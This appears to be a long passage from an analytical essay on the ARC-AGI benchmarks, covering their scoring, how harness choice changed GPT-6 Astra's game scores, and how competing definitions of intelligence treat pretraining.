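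The third version, which consists of games, is a partial exception. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game takes a 400-line program, a shared program of 400 lines or fewer would count against the pair. This is a practical use of description length, but it only helps to select the games, so Hernández-Orallo is right about the scoring. His criticism matters most when people treat an ARC-AGI score as a measurement of Chollet's quantity, and less when they use the tests to find things that people learn easily and machines don't.

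### Versions 1 and 2

The winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on the puzzles stayed around 34%.

Scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test. The breakthrough in the 2024 competition was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. The best entry reached 55.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then did well by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answered. According to the technical report for version 3, such models were the first systems based on language models to show non-zero fluid intelligence. The report adds that base models without test-time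 adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 because they can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data.

The contrast is good evidence that the puzzles require some work on the spot. It doesn't show that extra thinking time was the only cause, because developers also give reasoning models extra training in reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, which often apply in several steps or depend on each other. More than 400 people without special training helped calibrate it. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. A year after the launch, The Decoder described both versions as effectively saturated.

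The designers doubt that these high scores reflect only reasoning. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule in the hidden set. Each hidden puzzle would still be new in its details, but its generalization difficulty would be much lower.

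In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles were given as grids of numbers, and the prompt included neither the name ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stands for. The model's reasoning nevertheless used green for 3 and magenta for 6, as ARC-AGI does. Its training data had clearly included the format, and the puzzles and their colour code had been public for years. The test doesn't show how many points this familiarity was worth.

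### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with turn-based games in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and cell selection. An AI system receives the prompt "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", with no explanation of what winning involves or what the keys do.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction to the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers excluded words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

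To make overfitting harder, ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and half are for the offline competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with earlier versions.

The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. The baseline for a level also excludes anyone who got stuck. If five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest of their action counts, so it represents a typical successful player.

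### From action counts to a score

The score for a level compares the human baseline, h, with the number of actions the AI used, a:

level score = (h / a)²

The score for a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI takes, squared, so extra actions lower it sharply. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. At 100 actions it would get 1%, but the test stops an AI once it has used five times the baseline, when it could earn at most 4% for the level.

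Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%, although it completed four of the five levels. An AI that beats the baseline on a level can earn somewhat more than full credit for it. The extra credit can make up for a weaker result on another level of the same game, but it can't make up for an unfinished level or raise the game's score above 100%.

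Action efficiency is closer to Chollet's formula than the puzzle scores are, but the number of actions is only a rough estimate of experience. An action that reveals a new rule counts the same as one that moves a piece along a known path, whereas experience as Chollet defines it would include only the new information. The score still doesn't account for priors.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of any frontier model. An AI that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%, so even the best models at the time were failing or wasting actions on the first levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores.

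| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 have almost the same score on the puzzles, but their scores on the games differ by more than 90 points. So the games measured something the puzzles no longer did, at least for the few months before the leading models mastered the games. But the version 3 scores depend heavily on how ARC Prize ran the models.

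### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A model needs software, called a harness, that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can leave itself notes in its visible reply, which carries over to the next turn, but its private reasoning does not carry over. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It preserves the private reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

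ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, at six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
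| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The amount of reasoning made little difference to Astra's results when it could keep its reasoning between turns, but a large difference when it couldn't. In the standard harness, a model has to put what it will need in its notes and work out the rest again on the next turn, which also explains much of the extra cost. On games solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it wrote more of its thinking in the visible reply, which it could still read a turn later.

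OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem before it released Astra. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings, retained reasoning and condensed history. With both on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

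There is a reasonable argument for each harness. The standard one runs all developers' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter makes the fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking and it gives a model a similar memory. It also contains no advice about the games.

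The Provider Adapter differs from harnesses that researchers wrote specifically for ARC-AGI-3. With one of these, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. The researchers had designed the harness using a few of the public games, and their strategies did not transfer. Such a score partly measures the researchers' understanding of the games, which is why the technical report had announced that official scores would use no harness. After testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish labeled results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

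The choice of harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, whereas Astra ranks above Fable in the main table.

### What a game cost

ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Players tried about nine games per session, which is about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, roughly 27 times the human fee before bonuses.

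ARC Prize suggests that the energy a brain uses may be a closer match for the cost of computing. It estimates that a brain running at 20 watts uses about 0.6 cents of electricity per session, or 0.067 cents per game. By that measure, Astra looks half a million times as expensive. The comparison is lopsided because Astra's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity, while the brain's figure leaves out food, housing and decades of upbringing. The comparison of fees is more useful to somebody deciding whom to hire, though neither comparison affects the ARC-AGI-3 score.

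### Astra's notes and tools

Astra kept notes on the games in a shorthand of its own, a little like algebra. One note listed a series of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 were the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes matched each control to its coordinates, or gave the turn and the player's position and facing direction. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

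A few symbols that predict how a game will behave are a compressed description of it, so the notes fit the view that good learners compress what they see. They are weaker evidence that compact notes caused the success, because Astra did much worse in the standard harness, where it had only its notes to work from. Either the notes lacked something important, or rebuilding a plan from them on every turn introduced mistakes.

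In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

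### The 2026 competitions

The models in the table run in their developers' data centres. ARC Prize also holds competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Entries to these competitions must run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize (2026) offered $2 million across two contests, one for ARC-AGI-2 and one for ARC-AGI-3. The target for ARC-AGI-2 was 85%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 was the last year for that contest, so the grand prize would go to the top score even if no entry reached the target.

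The organisers announced the results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that contest remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards of the two contests. It uses an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the permitted hardware, which for the games was a single graphics card for nine hours. The system tests an idea about the rules with a short series of actions, then saves what it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and any useful code to files it can read later. Its weights are never trained on the test games, so everything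 it learns about a game is in its context and its files.

This is a clear case of acquiring a skill during the test, but the system also relied heavily on preparation. Frieder trained some versions by reinforcement learning on records of the system at work, and attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than a single decisive one. Under Chollet's formula, whatever those choices contributed to solving the games would count as priors or experience. The competition score does not account for that contribution, and the official leaderboard for commercial models tries to exclude systems prepared this way.

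Small models can also solve some of the puzzles. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well above the previous year's winning score, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

### What ARC Prize concluded

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. It thought an AI that finished a game might still need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now says this is still true of brute-force methods but not of frontier models. Frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

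This was a specific prediction about learning from little experience, and it failed within six months, so the result is stronger evidence of progress than a high score on a knowledge test would be. The main doubt is whether Astra had practised on similar games. The technical report warns that developers could generate large numbers of imitations, and no one can tell from a score whether they did. The private games have different mechanics, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

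ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. In the real world, the same action may have different results, and people may not know in advance what counts as success.

This position is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers every skill a human can acquire. A test of 55 games can show that a system doesn't meet that definition, but can't show that it does. In 2025 ARC Prize had also described AGI as the point at which nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By that standard, each saturated test removes one known gap, and the designers then have to look for another. Critics could fairly object that the search has no agreed end, since failing to find a gap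 may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The organisers call this the invention gap. They also see the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, in recent AI proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the equations of fluid flow. The first three versions were designed around tasks that ordinary people find fairly easy, and a test of invention could depart from that principle. Most people can learn a new game in minutes, but few can produce an original idea on demand, so the designers may have to either accept a lower human baseline or ask only for modest inventions.

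## Whether scaled predictors count as progress under each definition

GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people did, but how much that matters depends on the definition of intelligence. Little is public about how Astra works, so a hypothetical model with known numbers makes the differences between definitions easier to see. Suppose a model has a trillion 16-bit weights. Its developers first trained it to predict 60 terabytes of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers. It can now learn an unfamiliar game in about half as many actions as a person needs.

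### Code length, expected reward and C-test difficulty

On new text, the model needs 0.6 bits per byte, while an ordinary compressor needs 2. It therefore shrinks a gigabyte of text to 75 megabytes, compared with 250. But its weights take up 2 terabytes, and adding them makes the total 8,000 times as large as the ordinary compressor's. With its weights counted, the model saves space only when there are more than about 11 terabytes of text. If it compressed its whole training corpus at the same rate, the total with weights would be 6.5 terabytes, while the ordinary compressor would need 15. So whether the model does better on a compression test depends on the amount of text and whether the weights count.

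Neither total reflects how well the model plays the games. Suppose that before reinforcement learning it needed 0.58 bits per byte and couldn't finish a single game. The extra training taught it to play but made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so the model became about 3% worse as measured by code length.

Playing well raises the model's universal intelligence score, however the model learned to play, but the increase is tiny. Suppose a game took only 20 bits to describe, far fewer than a real one, and the model earned 0.98 where a person earned 0.9. The model's lead would add 0.08 × 2⁻²⁰, or less than one ten-millionth, to its score. The same lead in a hundred such games would add less than 0.00001, while improving from 0.90 to 0.91 in an environment with a 2-bit description would add 0.0025. The model counts as progress under this definition if it does no worse elsewhere,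 but learning new games contributes very little to that progress.

The C-test would express the model's ability in bits. Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each model's success rate on items of increasing difficulty. The curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, falls to two-thirds at 129 bits and to one-third at 190. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the figures are 69 and 105. The two models would therefore reach a 50% success rate at difficulties about 73 bits apart. Each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search, so 73 more bits would make the search about 10²² times as long. No developer has increased computing power by nearly that much, so the stronger model must be using what it has learned to decide where to look.

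The C-test counts this as ability, however much training it took. That helps explain why ability on the C-test correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, across the ten models with a published index score. Astra didn't take the C-test, and an evaluator couldn't work out the imaginary model's result from its success at games.

### Three ways to count pretraining in Chollet's formula

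Chollet's formula divides skill and generalization difficulty by priors and experience, so a model's score depends on whether its pretraining counts as either priors or experience. Suppose the shortest program that plays a new game well is 1,000 bits long. Before the first move, the model's weights already contain 600 of those bits, and it gets the other 400 from playing. A person starts with 300 and gets 700 from playing. Both reach full skill, which is scored as 1.

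Chollet defines generalization difficulty in two ways. The simpler version is the share of the solution missing from the best training-time program. His final formula uses a "developer-aware" version, which is the share missing from that program and the initial system together. Relevant knowledge that a system has at the start therefore lowers its score twice, by raising priors and by reducing generalization difficulty, whether that knowledge came from a programmer or from data.

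In this example, the best training-time program lacks 500 of the 1,000 bits. If half of what each player already knows helps fill that gap, it shrinks to 200 bits for the model and 350 for the person, so their generalization difficulties are 0.2 and 0.35.

| How earlier learning counts | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| As knowledge of the task | 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.20 | 0.35 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.35 |
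| As past experience | 0.2 / (3.0 + 0.4) = 0.06 | 0.35 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.32 |
| As learning how to learn | 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |

In the first row, the finished model is the starting point, so the 600 bits in its weights count as priors. This is the most natural reading of Chollet's formal model, in which a system begins each task with only what is built into it.

The second row starts with an untrained network and counts the text as part of its training. Chollet adds up the relevant new information at every step, so if a slow learner needs the same information several times, it is counted each time. If the network had to receive each of the 600 bits five times before retaining them, pretraining adds 3,000 bits, or 3.0. The person starts at birth with 200 innate bits and learns another 100 before the game, each after two exposures. Pretraining can therefore count against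 the network much more when it is treated as experience than when it is treated as prior knowledge.

The third row assumes that everything the two players brought to the game was a general ability to learn. Chollet doesn't want evaluators to correct for this ability, because in his view such priors "are intelligence". So neither player has any priors to count, the generalization difficulty returns to 0.5 for both, and the model scores well above the person.

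Reading a vast amount of text probably teaches a model both facts and ways of learning. If half of what each player brought to the game was knowledge of the task and the other half was a way of learning, both would score exactly 0.5. Two people who disagree about whether the model is behind or ahead of the person may therefore agree about everything that happened in the game, and disagree only about what kind of thing pretraining taught.

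### What was already in the weights

A large corpus doesn't in itself count against a model, because Chollet's formula includes only information that helps with the task, apart from a small penalty for finding the right piece of knowledge among many. Suppose the weights contained just 50 of the game's 1,000 bits and the model got the other 950 by playing. Its priors would be 0.05, its experience 0.95 and its generalization difficulty 0.475, for a result of about 0.48. That is higher than the person's 0.35 when earlier learning counts as knowledge. In that case, if the model took fewer actions, it would have learned more from each one.

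Researchers could therefore test how much of a new game's solution was already in the weights. A developer could train two models in the same way but remove everything about games from one model's corpus. If both needed about the same number of actions to solve the new game, knowledge of other games contributed little. If the model trained without games needed five times as many, much of the other model's apparent learning speed came from the game material in its training data. The experiment would be expensive, and an outsider couldn't run it on a commercial model.

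Chollet's original advice was stricter. In 2019 he recommended comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors, and wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that when a system has a lot of task-specific knowledge, its score reflects how cleverly its developers provided that knowledge. By this rule, comparing Astra with human players is fair only if its additional knowledge is mostly useless in the games. The games leave out language and cultural symbols, but a new game can still combine familiar ideas, such as carrying an object to a target or avoiding a guard, and a model may have read thousands of descriptions of these ideas.

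### A lookup table that seems to learn

A version of Ned Block's lookup table shows what Chollet's definition does and doesn't exclude. The table lists the next action for every possible history of play. With five keys and 100 moves, there are about 10⁷⁰ sequences of key presses, before counting the different screens. Suppose a machine using this table plays every new game exactly as well as the imaginary model. It would get the same universal intelligence score as the model, because its actions are the same.

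The table's score under Chollet's definition depends on how it was made. If people solved every game in advance and stored the answers in the table, its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0, so it scores zero. But if the table was filled in by a 10,000-bit learning program working out how the program would respond to each possible history, the enormous table has a Kolmogorov complexity of only about 10,000 bits, because the program can reproduce all of it.

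An object can't contain more information about other things than it contains in total. If 10,000 bits are spread over a million unrelated games, there is almost no information about the solution to any one of them. The table would therefore have low priors for most games and would score about as well as the learning program. Chollet's measure penalises stored solutions in any form, not tables as such. Calling a language model a giant lookup table is therefore not enough to show that it would score badly. A critic would also have to show that its weights contain the solutions to the test.

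### Evolution and the newborn

Defenders of large models often reply that people have had pretraining too, through hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet accepts that people are born with useful knowledge but describes evolution as an "extremely low-bandwidth" way of passing it on. Natural selection can encode only facts that affect survival and stay true for a very long time. He infers that people can't have much innate knowledge that is unique to humans, and that they share most of what they have with other primates.

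The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it can hold no more than 750 megabytes. The imaginary model's weights take up about 2,700 times as much space. This supports Chollet's point about capacity, but it doesn't show how much the genome or the weights contain about a particular game, since a solution a few thousand bits long would fit easily into both.

A fair comparison must also count human evolution and model training in the same way. If the text corpus counts as experience, so do the lives of all the animals whose survival shaped human brains, and evolution may have required far more repetition of the same information than any neural network does. Trained weights count as priors if the results of evolution do. The ARC-AGI tests avoid some of this problem by limiting their tasks to Core Knowledge.

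A newborn has much less knowledge to count as priors than a chess master, but this doesn't make the newborn more intelligent under Chollet's definition. He allows a comparison only at a level of skill that both can reach, and a newborn can't play chess. An evaluator could wait until the child learned, but would then have to count the years the child spent learning to see, speak and follow rules.

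An untrained network is like the newborn, and the trained model is more like the chess master. The network needed 60 terabytes of text to become useful, but once trained it may need only a few hundred actions to learn a game. The training method can therefore be very inefficient even though the model it produces learns very efficiently. People who ask whether "the model" is intelligent often don't say whether they mean the untrained network or the trained one.

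### Learning without changing the weights

The trained model's weights stay fixed while it plays, and everything it learns about a game is in its context. Chollet describes a skill program as a frozen version of a system's abilities at a task, including its ability to adapt to new situations within that task. The trained weights might therefore be a skill program, which he considers the unintelligent product of an intelligent process.

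However, Chollet says his separation between training and evaluation is only a conceptual device. In a real test, the whole system keeps adapting, and his formal model treats this as further training without feedback. A model that begins a game without a strategy and writes one as it plays fits this description well. The weights and the context together are the intelligent system, and the strategy is the skill program. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent a model from scoring well.

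Differences in memory matter once the game is over. Suppose the person remembers the game perfectly, while the model loses its context after each session. Over ten sessions, the person receives 700 bits of new information in total, while the model receives 400 bits each time, or 4,000 in total. The model therefore learns faster in a single session but much more slowly overall. Saved notes could remove most of the difference if the model stored the right things and could find them again. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test memory between sessions, because it measures how players do when they first meet a game.

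Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, considers such gaps important but doesn't conclude that progress is slow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030, but also that current models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive at work. He calls it naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. A model can therefore beat people at learning a game in one sitting and still be worse at learning a job over several months.

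### Separating prediction from what came after it

Chollet has aimed his criticism of scaling at pretraining on its own. The Decoder reports that he pointed to GPT-4.5, a very large model that scored only about 10% on his first set of puzzles, while people consistently score above 95%. His assessment changed when models began to reason at length during a test. In a December 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), he credited OpenAI's o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". In 2025, he still held in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization."

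These statements are consistent because o3 combined a larger predictor with a lot of computing during the test. It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet's ratio leaves out the amount of computing used.

There is still a good argument for giving pretraining much of the credit. *ARC-AGI-3* says that reasoning models can automate a task when the underlying model knows enough about the subject and there is an exact way to check answers. The report treats this dependence on knowledge as a weakness, because people can reason about subjects they know little about. But the dependence also implies that reasoning would achieve little without the knowledge that comes from prediction. Astra's later success is partial evidence against this account, since the private games had unfamiliar mechanics, although they did have exact rules for winning.

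It is hard to divide credit among the parts because they affect one another. For example, the effect of the harness, the software around a model, depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's standard harness, and an OpenAI employee estimated in kibae's discussion thread *GPT-6 Astra* that it would score about 30% with the settings used for Astra's best run. The change of harness would therefore add about 22 points to Sol's score, whereas it added 37 to Astra's, which rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage compared the two models' scores without mentioning that they came from different harnesses.

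The same problem arises with pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning. A developer could test a model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without extended reasoning. If reasoning helped only after reinforcement learning, both would be responsible for the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed to its performance on the games.

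When the harness preserved its context, Astra did almost as well with the reasoning setting at "none", so extended reasoning before each move can explain only a little of its score. Most of its ability must come from its training and from how it uses the history of the game. Because that training included reinforcement learning, the result can't be credited to prediction alone.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that four separate drivers of progress have all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing at test time, and the software that lets models act as agents. Someone who expects scale to lead to general intelligence can accept this list, but they would then be claiming that prediction provides a foundation for other methods, rather than that a predictor will become generally intelligent just by growing. This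 claim is more plausible but also weaker, since it leaves room for reinforcement learning to supply something that prediction can't.

### Sutskever on how badly models generalize

Ilya Sutskever's argument about compression explains how learning from one body of text can help with another task. He helped to build the models in question, so his view of them is useful. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks models are like the first, but with even more practice.

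Sutskever also said that evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for millions of years. It is a poor explanation for their skill at mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have shaped the brain. He took people's ability to learn these subjects as a sign that they may simply have a better way of learning.

Both of Sutskever's positions can be right, because a predictor can extract a great deal from its training data and still need far more data than a person. Astra's results, which came ten months after the interview, count against the idea that models always need more experience of a new task than people do. But they cover small games with fixed rules, and Sutskever was mainly talking about how reliably models apply what they have learned to real work. His comparison also included all the practice the students had done, which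 a count of actions in a game leaves out.

### Definitions that look only at performance

Other researchers avoid deciding how to count pretraining by leaving learning history out of the definition. "Levels of AGI", published in 2023 by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, rates systems by their performance and the range of tasks they can handle. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The team placed the chatbots of the time one level below Competent. The levels depend on what a system can do, so a student who learned in 100 hours and one who took 10,000 would get the same rating if both performed equally well. The ability to learn new skills also counts, as one of the abilities rated.

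*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives equal weight to ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence. It rated GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57% of the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories but did well in subjects such as mathematics. This definition can therefore penalize a model for forgetting each game, without dividing any score by the amount of training.

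Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further, arguing in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. They pointed out that leading models could handle many subjects, tasks and languages, and could learn new tasks from instructions or examples in a prompt. They argued that a system can be general without being good at everything, and compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose but far less capable than today's machines. On this view, Astra is a better general intelligence than those models, and it matters little whether it is the first.

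The strongest argument for these definitions is that employers and governments mainly need to know what a system can do. One popular version defines AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize considers this a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at known tasks by adding more data.

Overall performance is also an uncertain measure of progress, because whether one model improves on another can depend on which tests the evaluator includes. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compared two indexes that each combine several tests. Epoch AI's index, built from more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra first, ahead of 267 other models. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1.

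### Reactions to the saturation of ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he said it wasn't unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard, who writes about education, reads this as a claim about history rather than a claim that Astra had passed a test for AGI. The first smartphone could begin an era without having every feature of later ones.

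Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Chollet was impressed by the speed, because he had expected a leading model to take about a year to saturate ARC-AGI-3, depending on how much developers targeted it. In a statement reposted in kibae's thread, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated, and that new models would challenge views people had formed from earlier ones. Pixel Magazine reports that he also now expects AGI sooner than he did before.

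This is a significant change in his expectations, but not in his definition. In 2019 he wrote that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. Learning unfamiliar games comes close to that exception, so by his standard Astra's result is evidence of intelligence. The remaining doubts are about how much relevant knowledge Astra brought to the games and how far its ability extends beyond them.

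Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, thought Astra looked impressive and noted that multiple reports suggested a real advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when ARC Prize found Astra building them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust that ability is. He expects Astra to perform best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. OpenAI's report that Astra helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics fits his expectation, though it also shows how much a system can achieve in such fields.

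### Whether the dispute is only verbal

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing what disagreement remains. Banning "intelligence" removes some of this dispute. Everyone can agree that the imaginary model trained on 60 terabytes, needs 0.6 bits per byte and learns a game in half as many actions as a person, but whether this makes it more intelligent than the person depends on the definition.

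The choice of definition still matters because it affects what developers try to improve. Suppose one laboratory keeps the same training data and raises its model's average score on a set of useful tasks from 80 to 90. Another stays at 80 but needs only a tenth of the data. A definition based on performance counts only the first result as progress. Chollet's formula, with pretraining as experience, could favour the second if the network needed to receive each relevant fact fewer times. The laboratories could agree about both results and still disagree about which work to fund, and discussing what they want from AI would help them more than another benchmark score.

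Other disagreements remain whichever definition of intelligence people use. Marcus expects models to struggle with open-ended work, Patel thinks poor learning on the job limits their usefulness, and supporters of scaling expect current methods to keep reducing such gaps. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same unfamiliar job, with the same instructions and examples and no exact way to check the work, and comparing their results each week. If the models improved as fast as the people, that would be evidence against Marcus and Patel under any definition. If the models did well at first and then stopped improving, a high score on new games would have been a poor guide to how well they learn at work.

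Some people also suspect that critics of AI change their definition of intelligence whenever a machine succeeds, which the writer Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect." Chollet answers that a chess program's success shows the intelligence of its programmers. This is a fair reply for a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a model that works out the rules of a game its developers have never seen, since they couldn't have supplied that particular solution. Someone who still denies that this is progress needs evidence that the relevant knowledge was in the training data, or a prediction about where the model will fail.
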